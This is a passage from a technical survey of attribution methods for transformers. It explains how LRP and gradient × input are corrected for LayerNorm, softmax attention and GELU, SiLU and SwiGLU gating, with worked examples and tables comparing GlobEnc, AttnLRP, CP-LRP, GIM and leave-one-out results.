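Methods that analyse a transformer layer by layer, instead of running one backward pass from the output, can give inaccurate results if they include one learned scale but leave out another. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) studied this in BERT, where each block has one LayerNorm after attention and another after the feed-forward layer.

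Their method splits the vector at each position into parts that came from different tokens, and takes the length of each part as that token's contribution. It then combines the blocks by multiplying their contribution matrices. When a LayerNorm is included, the method divides every part by the standard deviation of the whole vector. This amounts to freezing the divisor, so the relevance collapse described above does not occur.

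They compared the resulting token ranking with the one from gradient × input, on models trained for sentiment classification of film reviews (SST-2), natural language inference (MNLI) and hate speech detection (HateXplain). The table gives the average rank correlations.

| LayerNorms included | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| First only | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
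| Both | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Modarressi and colleagues examined the learned scales to look for a cause. In each LayerNorm, a few entries have scales at least three standard deviations from the average. The scales of these outliers are strongly negatively correlated between the two LayerNorms, so when one LayerNorm scales an entry up, the other tends to scale it down. The researchers speculate that the two effects partly cancel. If so, including only the first LayerNorm would leave a few entries much too large, and these would dominate the length of every part. They did not test this by changing the scales.

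Gradient × input is also a weak standard of comparison, because BERT's normalisation layers distort it. Modarressi and colleagues take the length of each token's gradient × input vector, so its entries cannot cancel to zero, but the gradients still include the effect of each unfrozen divisor. The fall from 0.73 to −0.21 is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but the rise from 0.73 to 0.77 may be weak evidence about faithfulness.

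A full backward pass goes through every learned scale, so it avoids this mistake. The finding matters mostly to people who explain attention blocks in isolation or simplify a model by dropping operations that seem minor, one at a time.

### Layers that escape the correction

A program that corrects normalisation layers can easily miss one. Nishankar and colleagues worked with timm, a widely used library of image models that defines its own variants of the standard normalisation layers. Some of these variants have their own forward function, so modifying only the standard layer leaves them unchanged. The program still runs and the model's predictions are correct, but the relevance at each token sums to zero below an uncorrected layer. Nishankar and colleagues therefore modify each variant by name and stop the program if any normalisation layer runs without the correction.

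They also tested AttnLRP on image models that reduce the image's resolution in stages and contain layers for which AttnLRP has no rule. For those layers, the program falls back on ordinary gradients. The table shows the total relevance at the input as a fraction of the logit, where 1 is correct. It also shows how often the highest-scored pixel fell inside the object, over 100 images.

| Model | Total, rules missing | Pixel in object, rules missing | Total, their method | Pixel in object, their method |
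|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 98% | 0.77 | 96% |
| PVT-v2-b2 | 0.00 | 80% | 0.38 | 98% |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 84% | 0.13 | 96% |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 93% | 0.35 | 97% |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 89% | 0.16 | 96% |

The total relevance vanished on four of the five models, but the explanations still looked reasonable because a map that sums to zero still has a highest point. Locating the object is also an easy test here, since the objects are large and central. Placing the same blob in the middle of every image does very well on it.

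Their method is far from exact at the pixels, and on EfficientViT-B1 it keeps only 13% of the logit. They attribute the shortfall mainly to a convolution rule that favours positive weights. The method also changes several kinds of layer at once, so the better localisation in four of the rows is not evidence for freezing normalisation specifically. But the formula does predict the zeros for an uncorrected normalisation layer, and comparing the sum of the scores with the output is enough to detect them.

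### Rescaling as a real effect

The main objection to freezing the divisor is that it changes when a component changes. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured this for attention heads. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, and compared the change in the correct next token's logit with the head's direct effect. The direct effect is what the head's output adds to that logit through the skip connections, with the final divisor kept at its original value. This is the score the head would get from freezing the final normalisation and ignoring all later layers.

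The logit often changed less than the direct effect predicted, because other parts of the model compensated. Researchers call this self-repair. Some of it came from later attention heads and neurons, but some came from the normalisation itself. For a head with nothing after it except the final normalisation, Rushing and Nanda derive

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

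where S is the divisor before the replacement and S′ the divisor after it. If removing the head makes the residual stream shorter, S′ is smaller than S, and the normalisation amplifies everything that remains.

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term is then +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31. Freezing the divisor predicts a fall of 0.5. The ordinary gradient, which includes the head's effect on the divisor, predicts about 0.3 if the head's output is small compared with the residual stream. The uncorrected gradient is therefore more accurate for removing one small component from an otherwise intact model, at least at the final normalisation.

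The effect is common in practice, though its average size is uncertain. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, which they chose because it shows the effect well. Among the 2% of tokens on which the head had the largest direct effect, the ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 91% when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99% when they replaced it with its average output, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. This is probably because a useful head tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so removing its output shortens the vector.

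Across several models, they estimate that the normalisation makes up for an average of around 30% of a head's direct effect. The raw ratios were extreme, so they clipped each token's value to between 0 and 100% before averaging, and they advise treating the result as a rough indication only. They note that the same mechanism applies to RMSNorm.

Edin and colleagues accept that the compensation happens, and regard it as a reason to freeze. In their view, the ordinary gradient underestimates a component because it subtracts the amplification of all the others, while freezing measures what the component contributed before any rescaling. An extreme case supports their view. Suppose the vector (3, 4) from the first example is the sum of two identical components, each equal to (1.5, 2). Removing either one halves the vector, but RMSNorm scales it back up, so y₁ stays at 0.849. The ordinary gradient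 gives both components a score of zero, even though together they produced the entire output. Freezing gives each of them half of y₁, or 0.424.

Freezing the divisor has a further justification at the final normalisation, where the divisor is a single positive number that scales all the logits equally, apart from any learned shift. Changing it can make the model more or less confident but cannot change the order of the logits. Any reordering comes from the numerator, and freezing keeps the gradient through the numerator. The argument does not extend to earlier normalisation layers, because their outputs feed into further non-linear operations.

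The choice therefore depends on what the scores are for. The ordinary gradient is suited to predicting the effect of removing one small component, while freezing is suited to dividing the output among all the components or ranking components that overlap. If frozen scores are checked by removing components, the model's divisors will change during the test. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing LayerNorm during such experiments, or at least not replacing components with zeros, which changes the length of the residual stream most. Researchers have also fine-tuned GPT-2 to work without LayerNorm, which removes this conflict. In ordinary removal tests, where the divisors could change, freezing LayerNorm alone still improved both of Ali and colleagues' faithfulness measures on all nine of their datasets.

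## Correcting for softmax attention

Freezing the normalisation divisors leaves two sources of error in the attention heads. One is the product of attention weights and values. The other is the softmax, in which a position can gain weight only if others lose it.

CP-LRP and LibraGrad treat the attention weights as constants. AttnLRP instead uses its own rule to propagate relevance through the softmax, and GIM replaces the softmax's gradient with a softer one. The methods differ most in how much credit they give to queries and keys, the vectors that determine the attention weights.

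### What a head adds to the total

For a single query position, let aₖ be the attention score of position k, pₖ its weight and vₖ its value vector. The head's output is

o = Σₖ pₖvₖ

If the weights were free inputs, this would be an ordinary product, and gradient × input would return two full copies of the output's relevance, one to the values and one to the weights. The softmax alters the second copy. Over all the scores, gradient × input adds up to

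Σₖ aₖ · ∂f/∂aₖ = Cov(a, v) · ∂f/∂o, where Cov(a, v) = Σₖ pₖ(aₖ − ā)vₖ

and ā is the average score, weighted by p. The covariance is positive where high scores go with high values and negative where they go with low ones. It is zero if all the scores, or all the values, are the same.

Each score is itself the product of a query and a key, so the backward pass returns this amount twice, once to the query and once to the keys. Summing over all query positions t gives the result that Ali and colleagues state as their Proposition 3.1:

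Σ R(inputs) = Σₜ R(oₜ) + 2 · Σₜ Covₜ(a, v) · ∂f/∂oₜ

They assume that the scores and the inputs both have a weighted average of zero, but the equation holds without this assumption because the two extra terms in their more general formula are covariances whatever the averages are.

Suppose a head attends to two positions with scores 1.099 and 0, which give weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The values are single numbers, and f is the head's output.

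| Values | Output | To the values | To the keys | To the query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 4.648 |
| (0, 4) | 1 | 1 | −0.824 | −0.824 | −0.648 |

In the first row, the inputs receive 55% too much attribution. In the second row, the higher score belongs to the lower value, and the total attribution has the wrong sign. Since the error depends on the head and the input, it can change which heads appear to matter.

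### Why redundant positions get no credit

The softmax also causes a problem that the total does not reveal. Let gₖ = ∂f/∂pₖ be the amount that f would gain per unit of extra weight on position k. Raising the score aⱼ changes the weights at these rates:

∂pⱼ/∂aⱼ = pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), and ∂pₖ/∂aⱼ = −pₖpⱼ for every other k

The chain rule then gives

∂f/∂aⱼ = gⱼpⱼ(1 − pⱼ) − Σₖ≠ⱼ gₖpₖpⱼ

The weights sum to one, so 1 − pⱼ is the sum of all the other weights. Substituting that sum leaves

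∂f/∂aⱼ = pⱼ · Σₖ pₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

A score therefore has a large gradient only if its position has a substantial weight and its contribution differs from those of the other heavily weighted positions.

Edin and colleagues illustrate this with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and values (1, 1, 0), for which the head outputs 1. The gradient for the first score is zero because g₁ − g₂ is zero and g₁ − g₃, which is 1, has a weight of zero. The gradient for the second score is zero for the same reason. Yet the first two positions together produce the entire output. If both their scores fall far enough, all the weight moves to the third position and the output drops to 0.

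The gradient is correct for each score on its own. If one score falls, its weight moves to the other position, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. If f is linear in the head's output, completely removing position j changes f by exactly the gradient above divided by (1 − pⱼ). Experiments that remove one position at a time therefore miss the same positions as the gradient does.

Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair, and it resembles the self-repair in normalisation layers. They also prove a version of this result for weights that are only close to zero. If gₖ is equal at all positions with weights above a threshold ε, the gradient with respect to the score of any such position j is at most ε · pⱼ times the sum of |gⱼ − gₖ| over the remaining positions k.

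To find cases in real language models, they took the top 1% of attention weights, ranked by pⱼgⱼ. They kept the sets of weights in which at least two positions exceeded 0.01, and counted a set as self-repair if the standard deviation of g across those positions was below a tenth of its mean. Every input contained such cases, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts show that self-repair is common, but not what share of the important attention it affects, and they depend on thresholds chosen only for plotting. A more informative result is that removing the two largest scores together in these cases consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

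### Freezing the weights

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants in the backward pass. The head then becomes a fixed linear map from values to output, and the usual LRP rule for linear layers applies. They call this the AH-rule. For each entry of the value vectors,

R(vₛ) = Σₜ [pₜₛvₛ / Σᵤ pₜᵤvᵤ] · R(oₜ)

As with LayerNorm, gradient × input gives the same scores after a small change to the code:

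`o = p.detach() @ v`

The values receive exactly the relevance of the output, so the covariance term disappears. In the self-repair example, the first two values receive 0.5 each.

Mehri and colleagues derive the same correction from their theory of FullGrad-completeness. They prove that a product of two FullGrad-complete functions becomes complete when the two branches of its gradient are multiplied by any constants that sum to one. The softmax weights are not FullGrad-complete, so Mehri and colleagues freeze them, as they do LayerNorm's divisor.

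Freezing treats the attention pattern as given and explains only what the head did with it. The queries and keys therefore get no credit. *Playing the Network Backward*, which recasts attribution as a two-player game, makes the same choice and describes the result as an explanation of the network "conditioned on its realized attention pattern".

In the first row of the table above, equal weights would have produced an output of 2. The match between query and keys raised it to 3, but with frozen weights the first value receives the full 3. A more realistic example is the prompt in which John gives an apple to somebody and the model should answer "Mary". Suppose the second "John" matters because it changes a later head's query, so that the head attends to "Mary" instead of "John". With frozen weights, that head passes no relevance back to the second "John".

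Freezing the attention weights helped less, and less reliably, than freezing LayerNorm. When Ali and colleagues applied only the attention correction, the activation curve improved on six of their nine datasets, got worse on two and did not change on one. The pruning error improved on six and got worse on three. But when they had already frozen LayerNorm, adding the attention correction improved both measures on all nine datasets, usually by a little.

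*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) provides some evidence from ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Replacing the paper's rule for the attention block with the full gradient lowered the localisation score from 0.711 to 0.624. The score measures whether the explanation highlights the object in the picture, which a faithful explanation need not do. The replacement also changed how the method handles the value projection, so the softmax may not account for the whole difference.

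### Equal split and a rule for the softmax

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) propagates a head's relevance backward in three steps and does not block the path through the attention weights.

1. **Weights and values.** Each product pₜₛvₛ passes half of its relevance to the weight and half to the value. If d indexes the entries of a vector, the weight receives R(pₜₛ) = Σ_d [pₜₛvₛ_d / (2oₜ_d)] · R(oₜ_d). The value's entry receives the same terms, added up over t instead of d.
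2. **Softmax.** Each score receives R(aₜₛ) = aₜₛ · (R(pₜₛ) − pₜₛ · Σᵤ R(pₜᵤ)).
3. **Queries and keys.** Each score is a sum of products of query and key entries. Every product receives relevance in proportion to its size, and passes half to the query and half to the key.

A tiny constant in the denominators prevents division by zero.

The equal split in steps 1 and 3 follows a general rule that gives each of N multiplied factors 1/N of the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues derive this rule from Shapley values with a baseline of zero. Setting either factor of a two-factor product to zero makes the whole product zero, so the two factors get equal shares. The split does not follow from conservation alone, since by Mehri and colleagues' theorem any two shares that sum to one satisfy conservation. The zero baseline is somewhat artificial for attention weights. A single weight can be close to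 zero, but the weights in a row cannot all be, because they sum to one.

The softmax rule comes from a linear approximation around the actual scores. Unlike the equal split, it does not conserve relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a softmax over N scores of zero still outputs weights of 1/N. They argue that it therefore behaves as if it had a built-in bias, which should receive some of the relevance. They also report that most earlier rules that forced the softmax to conserve relevance could become numerically unstable.

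In the first row of the table, the output is 3, which the equal split divides into 1.5 for the values and 1.5 for the weights. The softmax rule passes only 0.412 of the weights' share on to the scores, and step 3 gives 0.206 each to the query and the keys. The other 1.088 stays with the softmax's bias. This is a sensible amount because equal weights would have produced an output of 2, and the weights' half of that is 1, which is close to 1.088.

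In general, AttnLRP gives the head's inputs half of the output's relevance plus half of the covariance term, while the ordinary gradient gives them all of the relevance plus twice the covariance term. AttnLRP therefore reduces the distortion from the covariance but does not remove it, and it still gives almost no relevance to the scores of redundant positions.

Adding the same constant to every score can also change how the rule divides relevance among them, even though the attention weights and the head's output stay the same. For example, adding 1 to both scores changes their relevance from 0.412 and 0 to 0.787 and −0.375. A bias in the key projection can cause such a shift. Ordinary gradient × input has the same weakness.

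### A softer softmax in the backward pass

GIM is designed to estimate what would happen if several attention scores changed together. Edin and colleagues compare the problem of changing one score at a time to a firing squad, an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would be fatal. Stopping only one soldier would not save the prisoner, so testing one soldier at a time would suggest that neither caused the death.

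The forward pass stays as it is. In the backward pass, GIM recomputes the attention weights at a temperature T above 1,

p′ = softmax(a / T)

and uses p′ in place of p in the softmax's gradient. Dividing the scores by T moves them closer together, so the weights become more even. Positions that had almost no weight now have some, and if their values differ from those of the redundant positions, the gradient no longer cancels.

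Suppose the three scores are (5, 5, 0) and the values are (1, 1, 0), as before. The weights are then about (0.498, 0.498, 0.003). The table shows the effect of lowering the first two scores to zero, and two estimates of that effect.

| Calculation | Each score | Both scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lower one score at a time and add the two effects | 0.003 | 0.007 |
| Lower both scores at once | – | 0.330 |
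| Ordinary gradient, multiplied by the change of 5 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| Gradient with weights at T = 2, multiplied by the change of 5 | 0.095 | 0.189 |

The last row is much closer to the joint effect than the ordinary gradient. It leaves out the equal split, which GIM also applies, and the factor 1/T that the exact derivative of the softened softmax would contain. Including either would reduce the estimate. Edin and colleagues found the same pattern in language models when they compared both gradients with the measured effect of removing the two largest scores.

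But the temperature is not part of the model, and no theory determines its value. With a very high temperature, the estimate for both scores in the example would rise to 1.11, more than three times the true effect. Edin and colleagues developed the method by trial and error, and chose T = 2 based on results from one model on two datasets. They later found that the best temperature varied between models and datasets, and that very high temperatures made the explanations less faithful.

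Edin and colleagues also question whether the joint effect is always the right target. It is right when an intervention would change several interacting scores, but if only one would change, the individual effect is correct. In the firing-squad example, the joint effect is right for deciding who was responsible but wrong for predicting what happens if one soldier misses. For a component in an early layer, it is hard to know which later scores would change, because the number of paths through the network grows exponentially with depth. GIM assumes that all the interacting scores change, which Edin and colleagues call a naive assumption that may fail for some inputs, models and interventions.

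They have a similar doubt about the equal split between queries and keys, which GIM borrows from AttnLRP. Halving the gradient is accurate if the removed component completely determines both the queries and the keys. But a single head's output is only one part of the residual stream and may influence the queries much more than the keys, in which case halving is too coarse.

### Equal split depends on the order of multiplication

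*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) identifies a different problem with the equal split. For example, a program can compute f = x₁x₂x₃ in two ways. At the point (2, 3, 4), both output 24, but the equal split gives a different explanation for each.

| Method | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, computed as (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
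| Equal split, computed as x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

In the first case, x₃ gets half of the 24, and x₁ and x₂ share the other half. In the second, x₁ gets half, and x₂ and x₃ share the rest. The function is the same in both cases, so the equal split violates implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function receive the same explanation. Leave-one-out satisfies this requirement because it uses only the function's outputs, and integrated gradients satisfy it too.

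The inconsistency comes from applying the two-factor rule twice. AttnLRP's general rule, applied to all three factors at once, would give each factor 8. The result for a simple product would then no longer depend on the brackets, but the program would have to detect that the two multiplications form one product.

The leave-one-out scores also measure something different from the equal split. Removing any factor removes the whole product, so leave-one-out gives 24 to each factor and the scores add up to 72, whereas the equal split divides 24 among the factors. The same difference arises when a query and a key come from different tokens, since removing either token can remove their entire product.

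Attention without a softmax, known as linear attention, is a product of three matrices, so a program can compute it as either (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV). With the first order, the equal split gives half of the relevance to the values and a quarter each to the queries and keys. With the second, the queries get half. You et al. tested this with two small networks that had identical weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. The networks classified MNIST handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, with 85% accuracy. For the leave-one-out scores, the researchers set one pixel at a time to zero and measured the change in the predicted digit's logit.

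| Method | Correlation between the two networks | Correlation with leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 and −0.07 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 |

AttnLRP gave similar but not identical explanations for the two networks. More seriously, it did not agree with leave-one-out. The order of multiplication cannot be the main cause, because integrated gradients do not depend on that order and still correlated negatively with leave-one-out. You et al. note that invariance is necessary but not sufficient.

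The test also does not transfer directly to ordinary transformers, because the softmax sits between the two products and regrouping them would change the function. The order in standard attention is therefore fixed, and the values always get half. But the example shows that this half results from how the computation is nested and does not measure how much the values mattered.

### Comparison with leave-one-out in BERT

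You et al. then compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP on BERT, a 12-layer text model, using film reviews from SST and IMDB. They masked one token at a time and measured how much the logit of the predicted class changed. They correlated these leave-one-out scores with each method's scores and averaged the correlation over the dataset. They also measured the gap between two curves, one from removing the lowest-scored tokens first and one from removing the highest-scored first, where a larger gap is better.

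| Method | SST: correlation | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

Freezing the attention weights more than doubled the correlation with leave-one-out on SST but made almost no difference on IMDB, whose reviews are much longer. You et al. suggest this is because words in longer texts carry more overlapping information.

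Two reasons have been proposed for why the softmax rule might cause errors. When all the scores are equal, the softmax still gives every position the same non-zero weight, so LRP spreads relevance over positions that may not matter. When the scores are large but similar, a linear approximation around them contains little information about what would happen if one were removed.

To locate the error, they started from AttnLRP and switched to frozen weights in some of the layers. These are some of the resulting correlations with leave-one-out:

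| Layers with frozen weights | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| 10 only | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

You et al. conclude that the softmax rule does the most damage in the middle and later layers. The SST results support this, since freezing only the upper half of the model did slightly better than freezing all of it. The IMDB results do not support it, since freezing the first six layers helped a little and freezing the last two reduced the agreement.

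The comparison also cannot show that the softmax rule causes the gap, because freezing the weights both removes that rule and replaces the equal split with one that gives everything to the values. Testing a version with only one of these changes would separate their effects. You et al. acknowledge that the gap reflects both changes. They also caution that they tested only BERT and small networks, and that masking tokens may produce inputs unlike any the model saw in training.

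### The case for AttnLRP

Defenders of AttnLRP can object that leave-one-out is a poor standard. It assigns low or zero scores to words that can replace each other, for the same reason that single removals miss redundant attention scores. In You and colleagues' results, ranking tokens by their leave-one-out scores produced a smaller gap between the removal curves than either LRP method did, and on IMDB the gap was less than half as large. The IMDB curves removed tokens in blocks of 16, however, which may have put single-token scores at a disadvantage. Agreeing more closely with leave-one-out therefore does not make a method better at finding the words that matter together.

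The removal curves do not clearly favour either method. AttnLRP was ahead by 0.04 on SST, which is too small a difference to interpret, and CP-LRP was ahead by 0.39 on IMDB. Freezing layers 2 to 12 gave a gap of 0.98. Freezing layer 1 as well reduced the gap to 0.79, although the correlation with leave-one-out was 0.52 in both cases.

Achtibat and colleagues report a much clearer advantage. They measured the same kind of gap for two of the models below. For the other two, they measured how often the highest-scored token was inside the correct answer to a question.

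| Model and task | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 6.06 | 6.19 |
| LLaMa 2-7b, IMDB | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Flan-T5-XL, questions | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7b, questions | 0.50 | 0.96 |

The ViT figures come from versions of both methods that use a noise-reducing rule in the linear layers. Without that rule, CP-LRP scored only 2.53, so the rule mattered far more than the treatment of attention.

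It is also unclear how much of the improvement on the language models comes from attention. Arras and colleagues point out that the early implementations of Ali and colleagues' method used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left the activation functions in the feed-forward layers uncorrected. AttnLRP corrects those as well. Achtibat and colleagues link the very large difference on Mixtral to its gated feed-forward layers and to the extra softmax that selects its expert sub-networks.

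Mehri and colleagues' deletion tests on a vision transformer roughly separate the effect of how a method treats attention from the effect of how it treats the feed-forward layers. Averaged over four image datasets, CP-LRP scored 33.9 and AttnLRP 40.6, where higher is better. Gradient × input with LibraGrad, which freezes the attention weights and also corrects the activation functions, scored 38.1. More than half of AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP may therefore come from the feed-forward layers. AttnLRP scored higher than LibraGrad on three of the datasets, but the two were practically level on ImageNet (38.5 and 38.6). The implementations may also differ in other details.

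The best argument for AttnLRP is that it can explain why a head attended where it did. CP-LRP freezes the attention weights, so every query and key gets a score of zero, however much it influenced the output. This makes CP-LRP unsuitable for finding the components that direct a later head's attention, a common aim in circuit research. Edin and colleagues criticise freezing for the same reason, and GIM, like AttnLRP, backpropagates through the queries and keys.

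*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) observes that existing LRP methods for transformers ignore positional encoding, the information a model receives about the order of its tokens, and that this breaks conservation. A head may attend to a token because of its position rather than its content. If so, a method that sends all the relevance of queries and keys to the word embeddings credits the word for an effect of its position.

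## Correcting for GELU, SiLU and SwiGLU

The feed-forward layers contain two kinds of gating. GELU and SiLU multiply a number by a gate computed from that same number. SwiGLU multiplies SiLU's output by a second projection of the layer's input. Both kinds inflate gradient × input, but they need different corrections. Within SiLU, only the sigmoid can be frozen without making the total attribution wrong. For the SwiGLU product, any division of credit between the two branches gives the correct total, but the choice can determine whether a token receives none of the credit or all of it.

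### When a number gates itself

*Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (2026) writes ReLU, GELU and SiLU in one form, x · G(x), where the gate G never decreases and goes from 0 to 1. ReLU's gate is a step at zero. By the product rule, gradient × input for any such function is

x · [x · G(x)]′ = x · G(x) + x² · G′(x)

The first term is the output and the second is a surplus, which cannot be negative because G never decreases. ReLU's gate is flat on both sides of zero, so ReLU has no surplus. For the other two,

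x · SiLU′(x) = SiLU(x) + x² · σ(x)(1 − σ(x))

x · GELU′(x) = GELU(x) + x² · φ(x)

where σ is the sigmoid and φ, the slope of GELU's gate, is the normal density. Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, derived the SiLU formula while adapting LRP to Mamba, a type of language model that carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention.

| x | SiLU | Surplus | Gradient × input | GELU | Surplus | Gradient × input |
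|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.033 | 0.166 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| −2 | −0.238 | 0.420 | 0.182 | −0.046 | 0.216 | 0.170 |
| −1 | −0.269 | 0.197 | −0.072 | −0.159 | 0.242 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.928 | 0.841 | 0.242 | 1.083 |
| 2 | 1.762 | 0.420 | 2.182 | 1.954 | 0.216 | 2.170 |
| 5 | 4.967 | 0.166 | 5.133 | 5.000 | 0.000 | 5.000 |

SiLU's surplus peaks at about 0.44, near x = ±2.4, and GELU's peaks at about 0.29, near x = ±1.4. Both are zero at x = 0 and close to zero wherever the gate is almost fully open or closed. For example, SiLU's surplus is below 0.005 at x = ±10.

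For positive inputs, gradient × input overstates the output only modestly, by at most about 28% for SiLU and 30% for GELU. Negative inputs are worse, because the outputs there are small and the error can be larger than the output itself. SiLU has its minimum at about −1.28 and GELU at about −0.75. Below these points the curve slopes downwards, so gradient × input is positive although the output is negative. A neuron that slightly lowers the chosen logit then gets a score for raising it. The gradient is still accurate for small changes, since increasing x slightly from −2 does lower SiLU's output. But setting x to zero would raise the output from −0.238 to 0, whereas gradient × input predicts a fall.

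The usual correction freezes the gate:

`a = z * torch.sigmoid(z).detach()`

Gradient × input now equals the output at every x. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use this for SiLU, and Mehri and colleagues for both SiLU and GELU. Arras and colleagues prove that it matches the LRP rule of passing relevance unchanged through an activation function, which AttnLRP also uses. LXT's *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?*, part of the documentation for the AttnLRP software, replaces the slope of SiLU with SiLU(x)/x, which is just σ(x). (The example code there returns a variable called `output` that it never defines, so it needs a small repair before it will run.)

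Halving the gradient, which corrects double counting in attention, does not work here. At x = 2, the attribution would be 1.091, well below the output of 1.762. Mehri and colleagues' result about sharing the gradient between two factors requires both factors to be FullGrad-complete, and the sigmoid is not. Freezing x and keeping the gradient of the gate also fails, because it returns only the surplus.

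Code that computes SiLU(x)/x divides by zero when the input is exactly zero. Arras and colleagues suggest treating the output as a constant there, reasoning that a zero output has no relevance to pass on. However, this can discard large contributions that cancel. If two tokens contribute 3 and −3 to a pre-activation (the input to the activation function), freezing the sigmoid at 0.5 gives them scores of 1.5 and −1.5, which are also their Shapley values, while treating the output as a constant gives both a score of zero. Exact zeros are probably too rare for this to matter much, and freezing the sigmoid directly avoids the division.

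### Two projections multiplied together

A SwiGLU neuron computes SiLU(g) · u, where g is the gate pre-activation and u is the up projection. Suppose it has one input, x = 1, with a gate weight of 2 and an up weight of 3. Then g = 2 and u = 3, and the output is SiLU(2) · 3 ≈ 5.285.

Gradient × input attributes 5.285 to the up branch, which equals the output. It attributes 3 · 2.182 = 6.545 to the gate branch, which equals the output plus three times SiLU's surplus. The total is 11.829, or 2.24 times the output. Halving the total leaves 5.915, still 12% too high. Freezing the sigmoid as well as halving removes the surplus and gives exactly 5.285.

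The size of the error depends on the gate. In general, the total is 2 + g(1 − σ(g)) times the output. In the table, u is fixed at 3 and g varies.

| g | Output | Gradient × input | Ratio | Halved | Halved, sigmoid frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.900 | 30.298 | 2.03 | 15.149 | 14.900 |
| 2 | 5.285 | 11.829 | 2.24 | 5.915 | 5.285 |
| −1 | −0.807 | −1.024 | 1.27 | −0.512 | −0.807 |
| −3 | −0.427 | 0.366 | −0.86 | 0.183 | −0.427 |

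Halving alone is nearly right when the gate's input g is large and positive. At g = −1, halving turns a 27% overestimate of the output into a 37% underestimate. Below about g = −2.2, the ordinary total has the wrong sign, which halving cannot correct.

The full correction takes three lines:

`a = g * torch.sigmoid(g).detach()`
`m = a * u`
`m = 0.5 * m + 0.5 * m.detach()`

The last line leaves the value of m unchanged but halves its gradient. Mehri and colleagues, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, and AttnLRP all combine a frozen sigmoid with an equal split. GIM halves the gradient at this product, but none of its three modifications changes the slope of SiLU. GIM, as Edin and colleagues describe it, would therefore give 5.915 in the example.

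### Which branch should get the credit

With only one input, how the two branches split the credit doesn't matter, because both shares end up at x. In a real layer, different tokens and components feed the two branches, so the split affects the attributions. As with the products in attention, conservation doesn't determine what the split should be.

One option is to freeze the whole gate, SiLU(g), and assign all the attribution to the up branch. This has been done for LSTMs, recurrent networks that use gates to control what enters and leaves a memory. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) argue in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* that a gate regulates the flow of information but is not itself information. They support this with a Taylor expansion around the nearest point where the product of gate and signal is zero. An LSTM's gate is a sigmoid, which never reaches zero, so the product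 is zero only when the signal is. The gate has the same value at that point as at the actual one, so it receives no attribution.

This argument does not apply to SwiGLU, because SiLU is zero when its input is zero. At g = 2 and u = 3, the nearest zero of the product is at g = 0, so the same reasoning would assign all the credit to the gate and none to the up branch.

The LSTM experiments favoured freezing the gate. Arras and colleagues removed up to five words from each of 1,849 film-review sentences, in order of their relevance scores. Giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate was among the best methods for finding words that mattered, while splitting it equally between them did almost no better than removing words at random. But an LSTM also multiplies its memory by a gate at every word. An equal split at that gate halves the memory's relevance with each word, leaving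 less than 0.1% after ten, which may explain much of the failure. A SwiGLU layer has no such chain of gates, and the skip connection carries relevance past it.

Their arithmetic test avoided the difficult case. The networks had to add two numbers from a longer sequence. The task usually includes separate markers that show which numbers to add, but the researchers removed them because it is unclear how much relevance a marker deserves. It is also unclear how much a gate deserves, since the gate may hold the evidence about whether something counts while the other branch holds only the amount.

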